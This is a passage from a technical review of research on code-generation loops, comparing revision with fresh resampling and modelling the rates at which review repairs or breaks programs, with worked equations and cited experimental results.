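| Prompt | Errors from a different task | 8 |
| Prompt | Real errors, controller no longer learning | 7 |
| Weights | Adapter trained on real errors | 8 |
| Weights | Adapter trained on shuffled errors | 10 |
| Weights | No adapter | 8 |

The placebo came out slightly ahead both times. But with only 40 tasks, a gap of two tasks could easily be chance, and İşcan had designed the experiment to detect differences of about four or five. The result therefore doesn't show that error messages are useless. The controller also did more than pass on the message, and any of its choices could have made the prompt worse. In the weights experiment, all three conditions received real errors in their last two attempts, so it tested whether training on errors helped the model use them,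 not whether seeing an error helps.

The results still complicate the case for outside checks. If a failing test is valuable because it contains new information, a model that receives that information should do better than one that receives empty text. İşcan's June study found this difference, but the July study did not, possibly because a small model can't use the information. Arimbur's results fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually repaired 73% of its failed HumanEval programs, while Llama 3.1 8B repaired only 30%. But there was no placebo, so it is unclear how much the messages contributed.

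An outside check can also help without guiding the executor. In all of İşcan's conditions, real tests determined whether a program passed. Huang and colleagues used an answer key in the same way for arithmetic, which kept correct answers from being changed but didn't explain what was wrong with the others. İşcan interprets the benefit of an external test as coming from testing each new program, so it is lost when a system only turns old test results into prompts or training data. On this reading, the loop needs the test mainly to decide which programs to accept.

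### Making the check binding

If the test's main job is to decide what to accept, the executor shouldn't be able to overrule it. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes adding verification to an agent as a separate layer that meets four conditions. The component that gives the verdict must be separate from the one that did the work. Ordinary program code must enforce the verdict, so that the agent can't treat it as advice. Each check must apply to one level of the task (the whole request, the plan or a single step), so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. Each level must also have a limit on rejections, after which the system stops and reports which level failed instead of returning its latest attempt.

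They distinguish gates, which are fixed checks such as a compiler or a test suite, from judges, which are model calls. A judge runs only on work that has passed the gates, and assesses what the gates cannot check. In the hotel example, the plan was incomplete because it didn't specify which end date to keep when joining overlapping ranges. Under this design, a check that caught the omission would send the work back to the planner, whereas in the loops described earlier the executor would usually have to patch the code.

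Afoud and Wu have so far tested only part of the design, in 47 runs on question answering with an 8-billion-parameter model. The two versions without verification produced no answer in ten attempts, because they kept going until they hit a limit. A version with verification and no planner answered eight times out of ten and declined the other two. Gates made eight of the nine corrections, with no extra model calls. Adding a planner made the results worse, and the pilot had no component for checking whether the parts of a plan fitted together. The versions with verification also had extra controls on repeated actions and long outputs, so the gates may not explain all of the improvement. The pilot provides better evidence about how to make an agent stop sensibly than about how to make its answers correct.

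### What nobody thought to test

The main objection to this view is that tests cover only what someone thought to test. Afoud and Wu accept that this is true of their own gates, writing that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". The faulty function would still pass the hotel's one test, however strictly a loop enforced it.

Huang and colleagues call code execution "the perfect verifier", but only where the problem description clearly specifies what the program should do, for example with unit tests. Even benchmark tests often don't meet this condition. In another of İşcan's records, from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 13 of the 48 cases that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones.

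A reviewer can help here by finding an input that the tests leave out and proposing a new test, which the system can run to give the executor a real counterexample. But if a model also decides the correct output, the test again depends partly on a model's judgment. This hardly matters for nested ranges, where the right answer is obvious once someone raises the question. Whether to merge closures on consecutive days depends on what the hotel wants, so someone has to ask the hotel.

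## The view that fresh attempts beat revision

If a test's main use is to decide which programs to accept, the executor may not need to see its failed program. The loop could instead resample, which means generating a new program from the original task and testing that. People who favour resampling point out that each round of review and revision uses tokens that could have gone to another independent attempt. A loop may beat a single attempt only because it uses more tokens, so the fair comparison is with as many fresh attempts as the same number of tokens allows.

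Suppose a model has a 40% chance of writing a correct program on each independent attempt. Three attempts all fail with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, so at least one is correct 78% of the time. Now suppose the first attempt was wrong, and that critiquing and rewriting it takes as much compute as two fresh attempts. Two fresh attempts would produce at least one correct program 64% of the time, so the round of revision would have to repair 64% of wrong programs to do as well.

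The 78% is only useful if something can pick out a correct program. Choosing one of the three at random brings the success rate back to 40%. Tests do better, but if they accept every correct program and one in five wrong ones, about 77% of accepted programs are correct, however many attempts the loop makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this ceiling holds in general, because more attempts don't make the tests better at rejecting wrong programs. A revision loop that stops when the same tests pass has a similar problem.

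The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently. A model that always solves the same four tasks out of ten and always fails the other six also has a 40% success rate, but gains nothing from trying again. If a model's code never accounts for nested date ranges, all three attempts will contain the hotel's bug, while a reviewer who mentions them once could get it fixed.

### Repair trees

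The equal-compute comparison goes back to Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* In their procedure, a model writes several programs and the system runs each one against the task's tests. If none passes, the model explains why each program failed and writes a repaired version, one or more times. They call the result a repair tree, in which the task is the root, the initial programs branch from the task, and the explanations and repairs branch from the programs.

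A tree with ten initial programs and one repair of each contains 20 programs, so the researchers compared it with 20 independent attempts. This count leaves out the tokens used to write the explanations, so they repeated the analysis with total tokens as the budget and found the same overall pattern.

On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles, GPT-4's pass rate with ten initial programs and one repair of each was 1.05 times that of resampling. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, the ratio was 0.97. In general, adding initial programs helped, while adding repairs of the same program seldom justified the extra computation. Olausson and colleagues suggest that having more starting points makes it more likely that one is close enough to correct to be fixed. A plan-execute-review loop usually revises a single starting point repeatedly, which is the less promising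 use of computation.

When a stronger model explained Code Llama's failures, repair beat resampling at every budget. On HumanEval, 9% of the 13-billion-parameter model's repairs passed when it explained its own failures, compared with 20% when GPT-3.5 explained them and 39% when GPT-4 did. But the comparison with resampling counts GPT-4's tokens the same as Code Llama's, and anyone paying for GPT-4 could ask it to write the program instead.

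They also asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with its own. Its explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the human ones in 7 of 80. In one task, the program had to name the candidate with the most votes, but GPT-4's code required more than half of all votes. GPT-4's proposed fix was to change "more than half" to "at least half", which repeated the misunderstanding. The participants could read two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so the comparison slightly favors them. Even so, it supports Kamoi and colleagues' view that writing the critique is the weak step.

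### Anchoring on a failed attempt

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the parts of a repair request to find out which of them help. The July 2026 experiment used versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 378 short Python tasks from MBPP+, which adds many more tests to MBPP. Each model made one attempt at every task, and then had up to eight retries at the tasks it had failed. There were four kinds of retry:

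- **Resampling:** the model received only the original task.
- **Placebo:** it also received its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect.
- **Execution feedback:** it received the failed program with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- **Reflection:** it received the same feedback, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

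All the retries used the same randomness setting, which avoids the problem with Arimbur's comparison. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with thousands of output tokens in brackets.

| Model | First attempt | Resampling | Placebo | Execution feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 (63) | 68.8 (90) | 68.8 (129) | 68.8 (345) |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 (76) | 70.9 (89) | 73.5 (84) | 74.3 (284) |
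| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 (49) | 80.2 (59) | 81.0 (55) | 82.8 (122) |

Resampling raised the smallest model's score by 18.3 points over a single attempt, compared with 12.2 points for execution feedback, and used about half as many output tokens. Showing a model its own failed program, without saying what was wrong, lowered its score relative to resampling by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 points at 3B. Both differences are too large to put down to chance. Adding the test result to the failed program gained back 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three sizes, and any of these could be chance.

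At 7B, reflection scored 0.8 points higher than resampling, which could also be chance, and used 2.5 times as many output tokens. The difference in total tokens is probably larger, because the table leaves out input tokens and reflection's prompts are longer when they include a failed program.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model that sees its earlier program stays close to it. When models saw their failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% under resampling. In a separate test, adding two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt made no measurable difference, so prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause. The harm also appeared in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where it was 13.8 points at 1.3B parameters and 4.5 points at 6.7B.

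These results partly conflict with İşcan's June experiment, in which real test results helped small models more than generic advice did. But in both experiments, fresh attempts did at least as well as attempts with real feedback.

A loop can also revise for a while and then start over. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) gave nine models six attempts at each HumanEval problem and cleared the conversation partway through, leaving only the original task. Restarting raised the share of problems solved from 72.6% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.1% to 92.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Devstral, which solved 94.5% without restarting, rose to 95.1% with one restart point and fell to 93.9% with another. Adnan and Kuhn chose each model's restart points from its results on the same benchmark, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

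### Whether larger models escape the anchor

The best reply to this view is that larger models make better use of feedback, and that a change across a whole repository takes too much work to keep redoing from scratch. Verma's results give some support to the first point, since seeing a failed program did the least harm to the models with the best first attempts. Part of this trend arises because better models have fewer failed tasks to retry. As a share of the tasks failed at first, the loss was about 17% for both the 1.3B DeepSeek model and the 3B Qwen model. It was between 6% and 7% for the 7B model, so anchoring does seem to have done less damage there.

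Arimbur's comparison points the same way, with repair level or ahead for the three larger models.

But Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that fresh attempts still beat revision with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable model than Verma's. They used 167 problems from LiveCodeBench and up to eight solutions to each. Fresh attempts did better whether or not the revising model saw error messages, and their advantage was largest on hard problems. Part of this advantage came from choosing the best of several solutions, since revision sometimes broke a correct program. When Gu and colleagues chose among the revised versions in the same way, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

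They also ruled out prompt length as the main cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code didn't lower Gemini's accuracy. Instead, models that saw an earlier solution explored less. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions, although it kept failing the same test. The models also reasoned much less once they had seen a solution. The experiment matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens, so the revisions probably used fewer tokens, which may explain some of the gap.

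Training may change this behaviour. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model on the whole cycle of writing, judging and refining competition programs. The model received a reward for each correct program, whether new or refined, and for each correct verdict. Once trained, it judged its own code without running any tests.

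The full system combined fresh attempts with revision, running 16 independent threads that each went through up to 16 rounds of checking and refinement. When two versions received equally good verdicts, it kept the earlier one, because refinement can damage correct code. The single program it chose was correct as often as a set of 16 ordinary attempts contained at least one correct program. But the system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, and the comparison doesn't equalise token use, so it can't show whether using the revision tokens for more fresh attempts would have worked better.

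The opposite kind of training, on examples of single bug fixes, seems to make revision worse. Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *The Art of Repair*, allowed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters ten patches for each of 217 real Java bugs. Llama 3.1 found a patch that passed the tests for 28 bugs when it produced all ten at once, and for 74 when it produced two per round over five rounds with feedback. For DeepSeek-Coder, after the extra training on single fixes, the count fell from 97 to 63. Llama 3.1's gain doesn't clearly show that revision beats resampling, because the ten patches produced at once came from beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs and tends to return near-copies rather than independent attempts.

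### Changes that are expensive to redo

Rewriting a short function takes little work, but an agent working in a repository has to find the relevant files, read them and run the project's tests before it can submit anything. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) raises this objection to repeated full attempts and proposes judging an agent's steps as it works so that the system can abandon weak ones early.

Fresh attempts cost a modest amount for problems the size of those in SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Replay*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report that ten attempts from scratch cost an average of $1.52 to $2.93 per problem, depending on the model and the agent software. They also tested a system that could reuse earlier work. After one full attempt, for each of the other nine, the system randomly either started again or returned to an intermediate step of an earlier attempt. If it returned, it restored the files to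 their state at that step and had the agent take a different step from there.

This reduced the cost by 11–17% and solved slightly more problems in every case. With Gemini 3 Pro, for example, the cost fell from $2.88 to $2.38 while the share solved rose from 75.4% to 75.6%. The agent kept what it had learned about the repository without building on a finished patch that might be wrong. The modest saving suggests that the cost of rereading the code is not a strong reason to avoid fresh attempts at fixes of this size. It is weak evidence about changes that take weeks, or about products like the million-line one Lopopolo describes, which nobody would regenerate because of one bug.

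Some work on longer tasks also favours starting again. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B agents for up to 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up GPU code. On a machine-learning task, the only one where they varied session length, agents averaged 52.7 out of 100 after 12 hours, barely more than the 52.0 they averaged after six. Taking the best result from several fresh six-hour agents therefore worked better for the same total hours.

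Fresh attempts had diminishing returns too. Across the 12 tasks, the first 20 independent agents achieved 60–94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Ten separate teams of ten agents, whose members shared notes on what they had tried, beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one task, which involved writing a computer-checkable proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19.0. Agents can apparently learn a good deal from notes on other attempts, including failed ones, when they have their own work to compare them with. Team members also copied each other, and single teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both.

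## Whether revision repairs more than it breaks

One argument for fresh attempts is that revision sometimes breaks working code. How much this matters depends on how often that happens, how often revision repairs faulty code, and how much of the code worked to begin with.

### One round of revision

Suppose an executor revises a large batch of programs once. Let $p$ be the share that are correct beforehand. Let $c$ be the repair rate, meaning the share of wrong programs that the round makes correct, and $g$ the damage rate, meaning the share of correct programs that it makes wrong. The share correct afterwards is

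$$p' = p + (1-p)c - pg$$

Take $c = 0.2$ and $g = 0.1$. If 50 of 100 programs start out correct, the round repairs 10 and breaks 5, which leaves 55 correct. If 80 start out correct, it repairs 4 and breaks 8, which leaves 76. The executor is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second it has more correct programs to break and fewer faulty ones to repair.

Revision helps when $(1-p)c$ is larger than $pg$, or equivalently when

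$$\frac{c}{g} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is 1 when half the programs are correct, 3 when 75% are, and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, an executor that breaks more than one in 19 correct programs leaves fewer programs correct than before, even if it repairs every wrong one.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Llama 3.1 8B revised its own answers to school-arithmetic problems, repairing 381 wrong answers and breaking 44 correct ones. Llama 3.1 70B revised its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, repairing 122 and breaking 159. Both models repaired 35% of their wrong answers, and the 70B model broke 5.4% of its correct ones, compared with 19.1% for the 8B model. The 70B model still lost accuracy because 89% of its answers were right at the start, compared with 17% for the 8B model. Across the 29 open models in the study, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the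 reading questions and 10 of 28 on arithmetic.

The same calculation applies to code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions. The reviewer read the problem and the draft and returned a final program without running any code, so one model call combined the roles of reviewer and executor.

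| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 96 |

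When Claude reviewed its own work, it repaired as many programs as it broke. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke 13 correct programs. Only ten of Claude's drafts were wrong, so even repairing all of them would have left fewer correct programs than before the review. Ten wrong drafts are also too few to estimate the repair rate well.

In some of the cases, which Xiang and colleagues read, the helpful reviews tended to fix one small flaw, while the harmful ones often discarded a working design. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct solution based on a sorted list with one based on a heap, another way of keeping data in order, and the new version failed the hidden tests. The instructions may have encouraged such rewrites, since the reviewer had to output a whole program every time without separately deciding whether to change anything.

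### What changes the two rates

The rates at which a model repairs wrong answers and breaks right ones can both vary. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, measured how much by recording whether each task was right before and after an added model call. Most studies, including Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4, report only the totals, which don't show how many answers the revision repaired.

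In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then solved them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it repaired 32 answers and broke 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 and broke 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Presumably both models often followed the solution they saw, which helped Mistral because Llama was much better at these problems. The experiment shows what can happen when a strong executor defers to a weaker adviser, but it doesn't test review, since nobody asked either model to criticise anything.

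A second experiment is closer to a coding loop. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks, then revised the 357 programs that passed the tests. Given only the task and its own program, it broke 28 of them. When Reitich added helper material written by Mistral, it broke 100. The material caused most of the difference, since 83 programs failed only with it and 11 failed only without it. The model revised only correct programs, so the experiment doesn't measure how many wrong ones the material would have helped it repair.

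Newer models break fewer correct answers when they revise, but many still lose accuracy overall. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), had seven models revise their own answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini did not change, while GPT-5 and the other three models lost accuracy. The three models that avoided a loss all had damage rates below 0.5%.

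That cut-off describes these models and tasks and doesn't follow from the equation. If revision breaks 2% of the correct answers and half the answers start out right, it must repair more than 2% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. If 95% start out right, it must repair more than 38%, and few of the models tested so far repair that many of their own errors without outside help.

Liu and Meng also changed the instructions to make the model verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and its 6.2-point loss became a 0.2-point gain. A 2% damage rate can lower the score by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several. The new instructions made almost no difference to models that rarely broke anything. Liu and Meng conclude that a good prompt can stop the damage, but making a model repair more of its errors probably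 requires training.

### Repeating the round

If $c$ and $g$ stay the same from round to round, the share correct moves towards a fixed level $p^*$ where repairs and damage cancel out. Setting $(1-p^*)c = p^*g$ gives

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides of the one-round equation shows how fast this happens:

$$p_t - p^* = (1-c-g)^t\,(p_0 - p^*)$$

If each round of revision fixes an incorrect program with probability $c = 0.2$ and breaks a correct one with probability $g = 0.1$, the expected share of correct programs approaches 0.67, and each round closes 30% of the remaining gap. A batch that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.55 after one round, 0.585 after two and 0.64 after five. A batch that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.76, 0.732 and 0.69 after the same numbers of rounds. The long-run share doesn't depend on the quality of the first drafts, so revision makes a batch worse if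 it starts above 0.67.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this curve and tested it. They write it as

$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t(Upp - Acc_0)$$

where $Acc_t$ is accuracy after $t$ rounds, $Upp$ equals $c/(c+g)$, and $\alpha$ equals $1-c-g$. They estimated both rates from a single round of revision, used them to predict the next several rounds, and then ran five rounds to compare. Their eight models are now old, among them Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, and their eight datasets included HumanEval. They didn't run every combination, but where they did, the predicted and measured curves were close.

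Yang and colleagues also tested the equation's predictions. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to six different values between 0% and 100%, it reached the same final level each time. When they used the answer key to stop revisions from making correct answers wrong, which makes $g$ zero, accuracy moved towards 100%. With the prompt "Are you sure?", accuracy on school arithmetic fell each round towards a level below where it had started. Accuracy that starts above $Upp$ therefore falls towards it, although they call $Upp$ an upper bound.

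Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning revision without outside feedback, because the long-run levels they measured weren't very high. This is too strong as a general conclusion, because the long-run level depends on the two rates. If the rates for Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's programs held for later rounds, which nobody has tested, the long-run level would be 93%.

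*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equation to five sets of mathematics problems. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the predicted long-run accuracy differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. The rates in the equation seem to come from runs on the same problems, which may partly explain the agreement. Wang and colleagues also tried to predict rates for each question, but the estimates were too unstable to use, so they went back to one average per dataset.

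### When approval stops the loop

So far the executor has revised every program in every round, but a real loop revises only the programs the reviewer rejects and stops when the reviewer approves. Four rates determine the effect of this difference. The derivation below uses invented numbers, not measurements.

Let $r$ be the share of wrong programs that the reviewer rejects (its recall), and $f$ the share of correct programs that it rejects (its false-rejection rate). Let $s$ be the chance that revising a rejected wrong program fixes it, and $d$ the chance that revising a rejected correct program breaks it. One review and revision repairs a share $rs$ of the wrong programs and breaks a share $fd$ of the correct ones. The reviewer approves a share $1-r$ of the wrong programs, which leave the loop still wrong.

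Let $A$ be the chance that a run ends with correct code when the program now under review is correct, and $B$ the same chance when it is wrong. Then

$$A = (1-f) + f\,[(1-d)A + dB]$$

$$B = r\,[sA + (1-s)B]$$

In the first equation, the reviewer either approves the correct program, which ends the run well, or rejects it, in which case the revision may or may not break it. In the second, the run can end well only if the reviewer rejects the wrong program. Solving for $A$ and $B$, and weighting them by the share $p$ of first drafts that are correct, gives the final share correct:

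$$Q = pA + (1-p)B = \frac{(1-f)\,[p(1-r) + rs]}{(1-f)(1-r+rs) + fd(1-r)}$$

Suppose 60% of first drafts are correct, with $r = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$, $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$. With no limit on rounds, every run eventually ends in approval. The equations give $A = 0.993$ and $B = 0.662$, so 86% of the approved programs are correct, after an average of 1.65 reviews. The table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time.

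| Change | Approved programs that are correct | Average reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 1.65 |
| Recall falls to 0.5 | 72% | 1.36 |
| Recall rises to 0.9 | 92% | 1.79 |
| Every revision of a wrong program fixes it ($s = 1$) | 92% | 1.44 |
| No false rejections ($f = 0$) | 87% | 1.53 |
| Revision never breaks correct code ($d = 0$) | 87% | 1.63 |

Raising the reviewer's recall from 0.8 to 0.9 helps about as much as using an executor that never fails to fix a bug. Damage to correct code hardly matters in this example, because the reviewer must wrongly reject a correct program and the executor must then break it, which happens in 2% of reviews of correct code. The loop with the worst reviewer finishes soonest, so quick approval doesn't show that the code is correct.

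The share of approved programs that are wrong is

$$1-Q = \frac{(1-r)\,[(1-f)(1-p) + fd]}{(1-f)(1-r+rs) + fd(1-r)}$$

If some first drafts are wrong, the bracket in the numerator is above zero whenever $f$ is below 1. The whole expression can then be zero only if $r = 1$, so with $r$ below 1, no executor is good enough to get the loop to 100%. With perfect recall, the reviewer rejects a wrong program until the executor fixes it, so every approved program is correct. This also requires $s$ above 0, so that the executor sometimes fixes a wrong program, and $f$ below 1, so that the reviewer sometimes approves a correct one. Otherwise, some runs never end.

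Measured recall can be very high on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent acting as reviewer rejected all 157 buggy programs it saw, but also 26 of 143 correct ones.

The formula also allows a comparison with resampling. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the share of accepted programs that are correct when a loop resamples until the reviewer accepts. In the notation used here, it is

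$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-r)}$$

With the same numbers this comes to 87%, after an average of 1.61 attempts, so revision does no better than starting again. The executor has a 60% chance of writing a correct program from scratch but only a 50% chance of fixing a rejected wrong one. However, revision usually preserves correct programs that the reviewer rejected by mistake, so it matches starting again once $s$ reaches about 0.56. The comparison also depends on how hard the task is. If only 20% of first drafts were correct, a 50% chance of repair would be much better than the chance of success from starting again.

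The loop would also end with more correct code if it continued after approval, leaving an approved program unchanged until the next review. The earlier two-rate equation would then apply with $c = rs = 0.4$ and $g = fd = 0.02$, and the long-run level would be 95% instead of 86%. Three reviews of every program would be enough to reach 88%, but that is nearly twice as many reviews as when the loop stops at approval. The gain also depends on the reviewer being able to catch errors in a second review that it missed in the first.

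### Whether the rates stay constant

Even if each bug has a fixed chance of repair, the average repair rate will usually fall from round to round, because the easier bugs tend to be fixed first. Suppose there are 100 wrong programs, 50 with a 40% chance of repair in each round and 50 with no chance. The first round repairs 20 of the 100. The second repairs 12 of the remaining 80, or 15%, and the third about 7 of 68, or 11%. Half of the programs will never be correct, but someone who extrapolated the first round's 20% rate and assumed that revision breaks nothing would predict that all of them eventually will be.

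Better models sometimes correct a smaller share of their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) reports that a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger one 16.7%, and suggests that the stronger model's errors are deeper and so harder to correct. If so, a loop's repair rate may fall when it is given a better executor.

Yang and colleagues found that both rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds for Llama 3 8B, although their tests included short-answer questions as well as code. The rates look less stable in longer coding work. In *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), the damage rate in repeated repairs of infrastructure code ranged from about 21% to 30% between rounds, and in *SWE-CI* (2026) it rose over time for most of the 20 models.

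A change in the mix of tasks can make a forecast less accurate even when the rates for each kind of task stay the same. Reitich estimated rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by less than one point on average. When all the new problems came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Rates measured on a benchmark of short functions are therefore a poor guide to how a loop will perform in a large repository, where the mix of problems is very different.

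The equations also assume that the result of the next round depends only on whether the current program is right or wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model saw only its latest answer, so it could not be influenced by reading earlier ones. An executor in a coding loop often sees every earlier critique as well, and may be acting on the same misunderstanding for the third time.

Reitich tested this assumption on a chain of two steps. Mistral solved problems with the help of Llama's worked solutions, and then Qwen 2.5 checked the answers and replaced those it marked wrong. Reitich measured the rates for each step separately and combined them to predict final accuracy. When he used one set of rates for all problems, his predictions on new problems were 12 points too high for pairs of linear equations and 11 points too high for the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for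 each type of problem cut these errors to 2 and 6 points. Most of the error therefore came from mixing different types of problem, and the rest could reflect what happened earlier in the chain or just small samples.

The remaining simplification is to treat every program as either right or wrong. The first revision of the hotel's function fixed one of its two faults, which counts as a failed repair even though only one line still had to change. Programs that start with several bugs may therefore have a low repair rate in the early rounds and a higher one later, whereas the rate falls over time when the easy bugs are fixed first.

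*Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the same equation to individual checks. It tracks the share of checks on which the code agrees with its specification, so fixing one of two faults counts as progress. According to the paper, the equation reproduces a completed revision exactly but can forecast a later one only if the rates remain stable. Such a forecast is less useful for deciding whether the program is finished, since code that agrees with its specification on 95% of the checks is still wrong.

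### Repeated blind spots

The approval calculation assumes that each review is an independent chance to catch a bug, but a reviewer may miss the same kind of bug every time. Suppose that 20% of wrong programs contain only bugs that the reviewer never notices, and that it always rejects the other 80%. Its recall on first drafts is still 0.8, and the other rates are unchanged, but the result now depends on what happens when a revision fails.

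If failed revisions leave the visible bug in place, the reviewer keeps rejecting the program until the executor fixes it, and 92% of approved programs are correct. This is higher than the original 86% because the reviewer no longer misses visible bugs by chance. If each failed revision instead produces a new bug with the same 20% chance of being invisible, the figure is 86% again. The blind spot does the most harm if every failed revision removes the visible bug but leaves an invisible one, as happened with the hotel's function. Only 75% of approved programs are then correct.

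A second approval doesn't help much in any of these cases, because a reviewer with the same blind spot as the first approves the same wrong programs. If the two reviews were independent, requiring both to approve would cut false approvals from 20% of wrong programs to 4%, and 97% of approved programs would be correct.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case, in which each wrong answer has its own chance of fooling a check. The answers that survive one check tend to be the ones most likely to fool the next, so each extra check catches a smaller share of what is left. In Han's example, half the answers are correct to begin with and a check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. Han compares independent checks with checks whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.3:

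| Checks that must all approve | Correct, if mistakes are independent | Correct, if mistakes are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

If a share $m$ of the wrong answers fools every check, then however many checks there are, the share of accepted answers that are correct can't exceed

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)m}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $m = 0.2$, the ceiling is 88%. This formula covers checking without revision, so it isn't directly comparable with the results above, but the cause is the same. Han also shows that extra checks can make things worse if reviewers keep rejecting the same correct answers, because correct answers may then be eliminated faster than wrong ones. These results are theoretical, and Han tested them on simulated data. Han advises changing the kind of check, by using a different model family or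 an outside tool, instead of adding more of the same.

An outside tool can miss errors too. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models, Ornith and Gemma, each attempted 72 coding tasks, and the system stopped as soon as a program passed the public tests. Of Ornith's first programs, 54 passed the public tests, but 17 of those failed the final tests. Of Gemma's, 49 passed and 9 of those later failed. Because the system never revised the faulty programs it had accepted, even an executor that could repair every rejected program could have solved at most 55 of the 72 tasks with Ornith and 63 with Gemma.

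## Whether the loop settles, and the comparison with iterative optimisation

The share of correct programs in a batch can level off while individual programs keep switching between correct and incorrect, so a stable share doesn't show that any one program has settled. If each round repairs 20% of the incorrect programs and breaks 10% of the correct ones, the share correct levels off at 67%. In a batch of 1,000, each further round then breaks about 67 programs and repairs about 67 others.

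People may expect a loop to settle because other iterative methods do. The rule in *P17*, for example, compares repeated review to training a neural network. Training usually levels off, and mathematicians know a good deal about why, so we can check whether the same reasons apply to a review loop.

### Code as a point on a slope

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function $L$ gives a number for how badly the network performs with its current settings $x$. The gradient, $\nabla L$, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the settings a little the other way:

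$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \nabla L(x_t)$$

Whether gradient descent converges depends on the step size $\alpha$. For a network with a single setting $x$ and loss $L(x) = x^2$, which is lowest at zero, the gradient is $2x$, so each step multiplies $x$ by $1-2\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $x$ shrinks by a fifth each time. With $\alpha = 0.7$, each step overshoots zero but leaves $x$ at 40% of its previous distance, so it still converges. With $\alpha = 1$, an $x$ that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever, and with any larger $\alpha$ it moves further from zero at every step.

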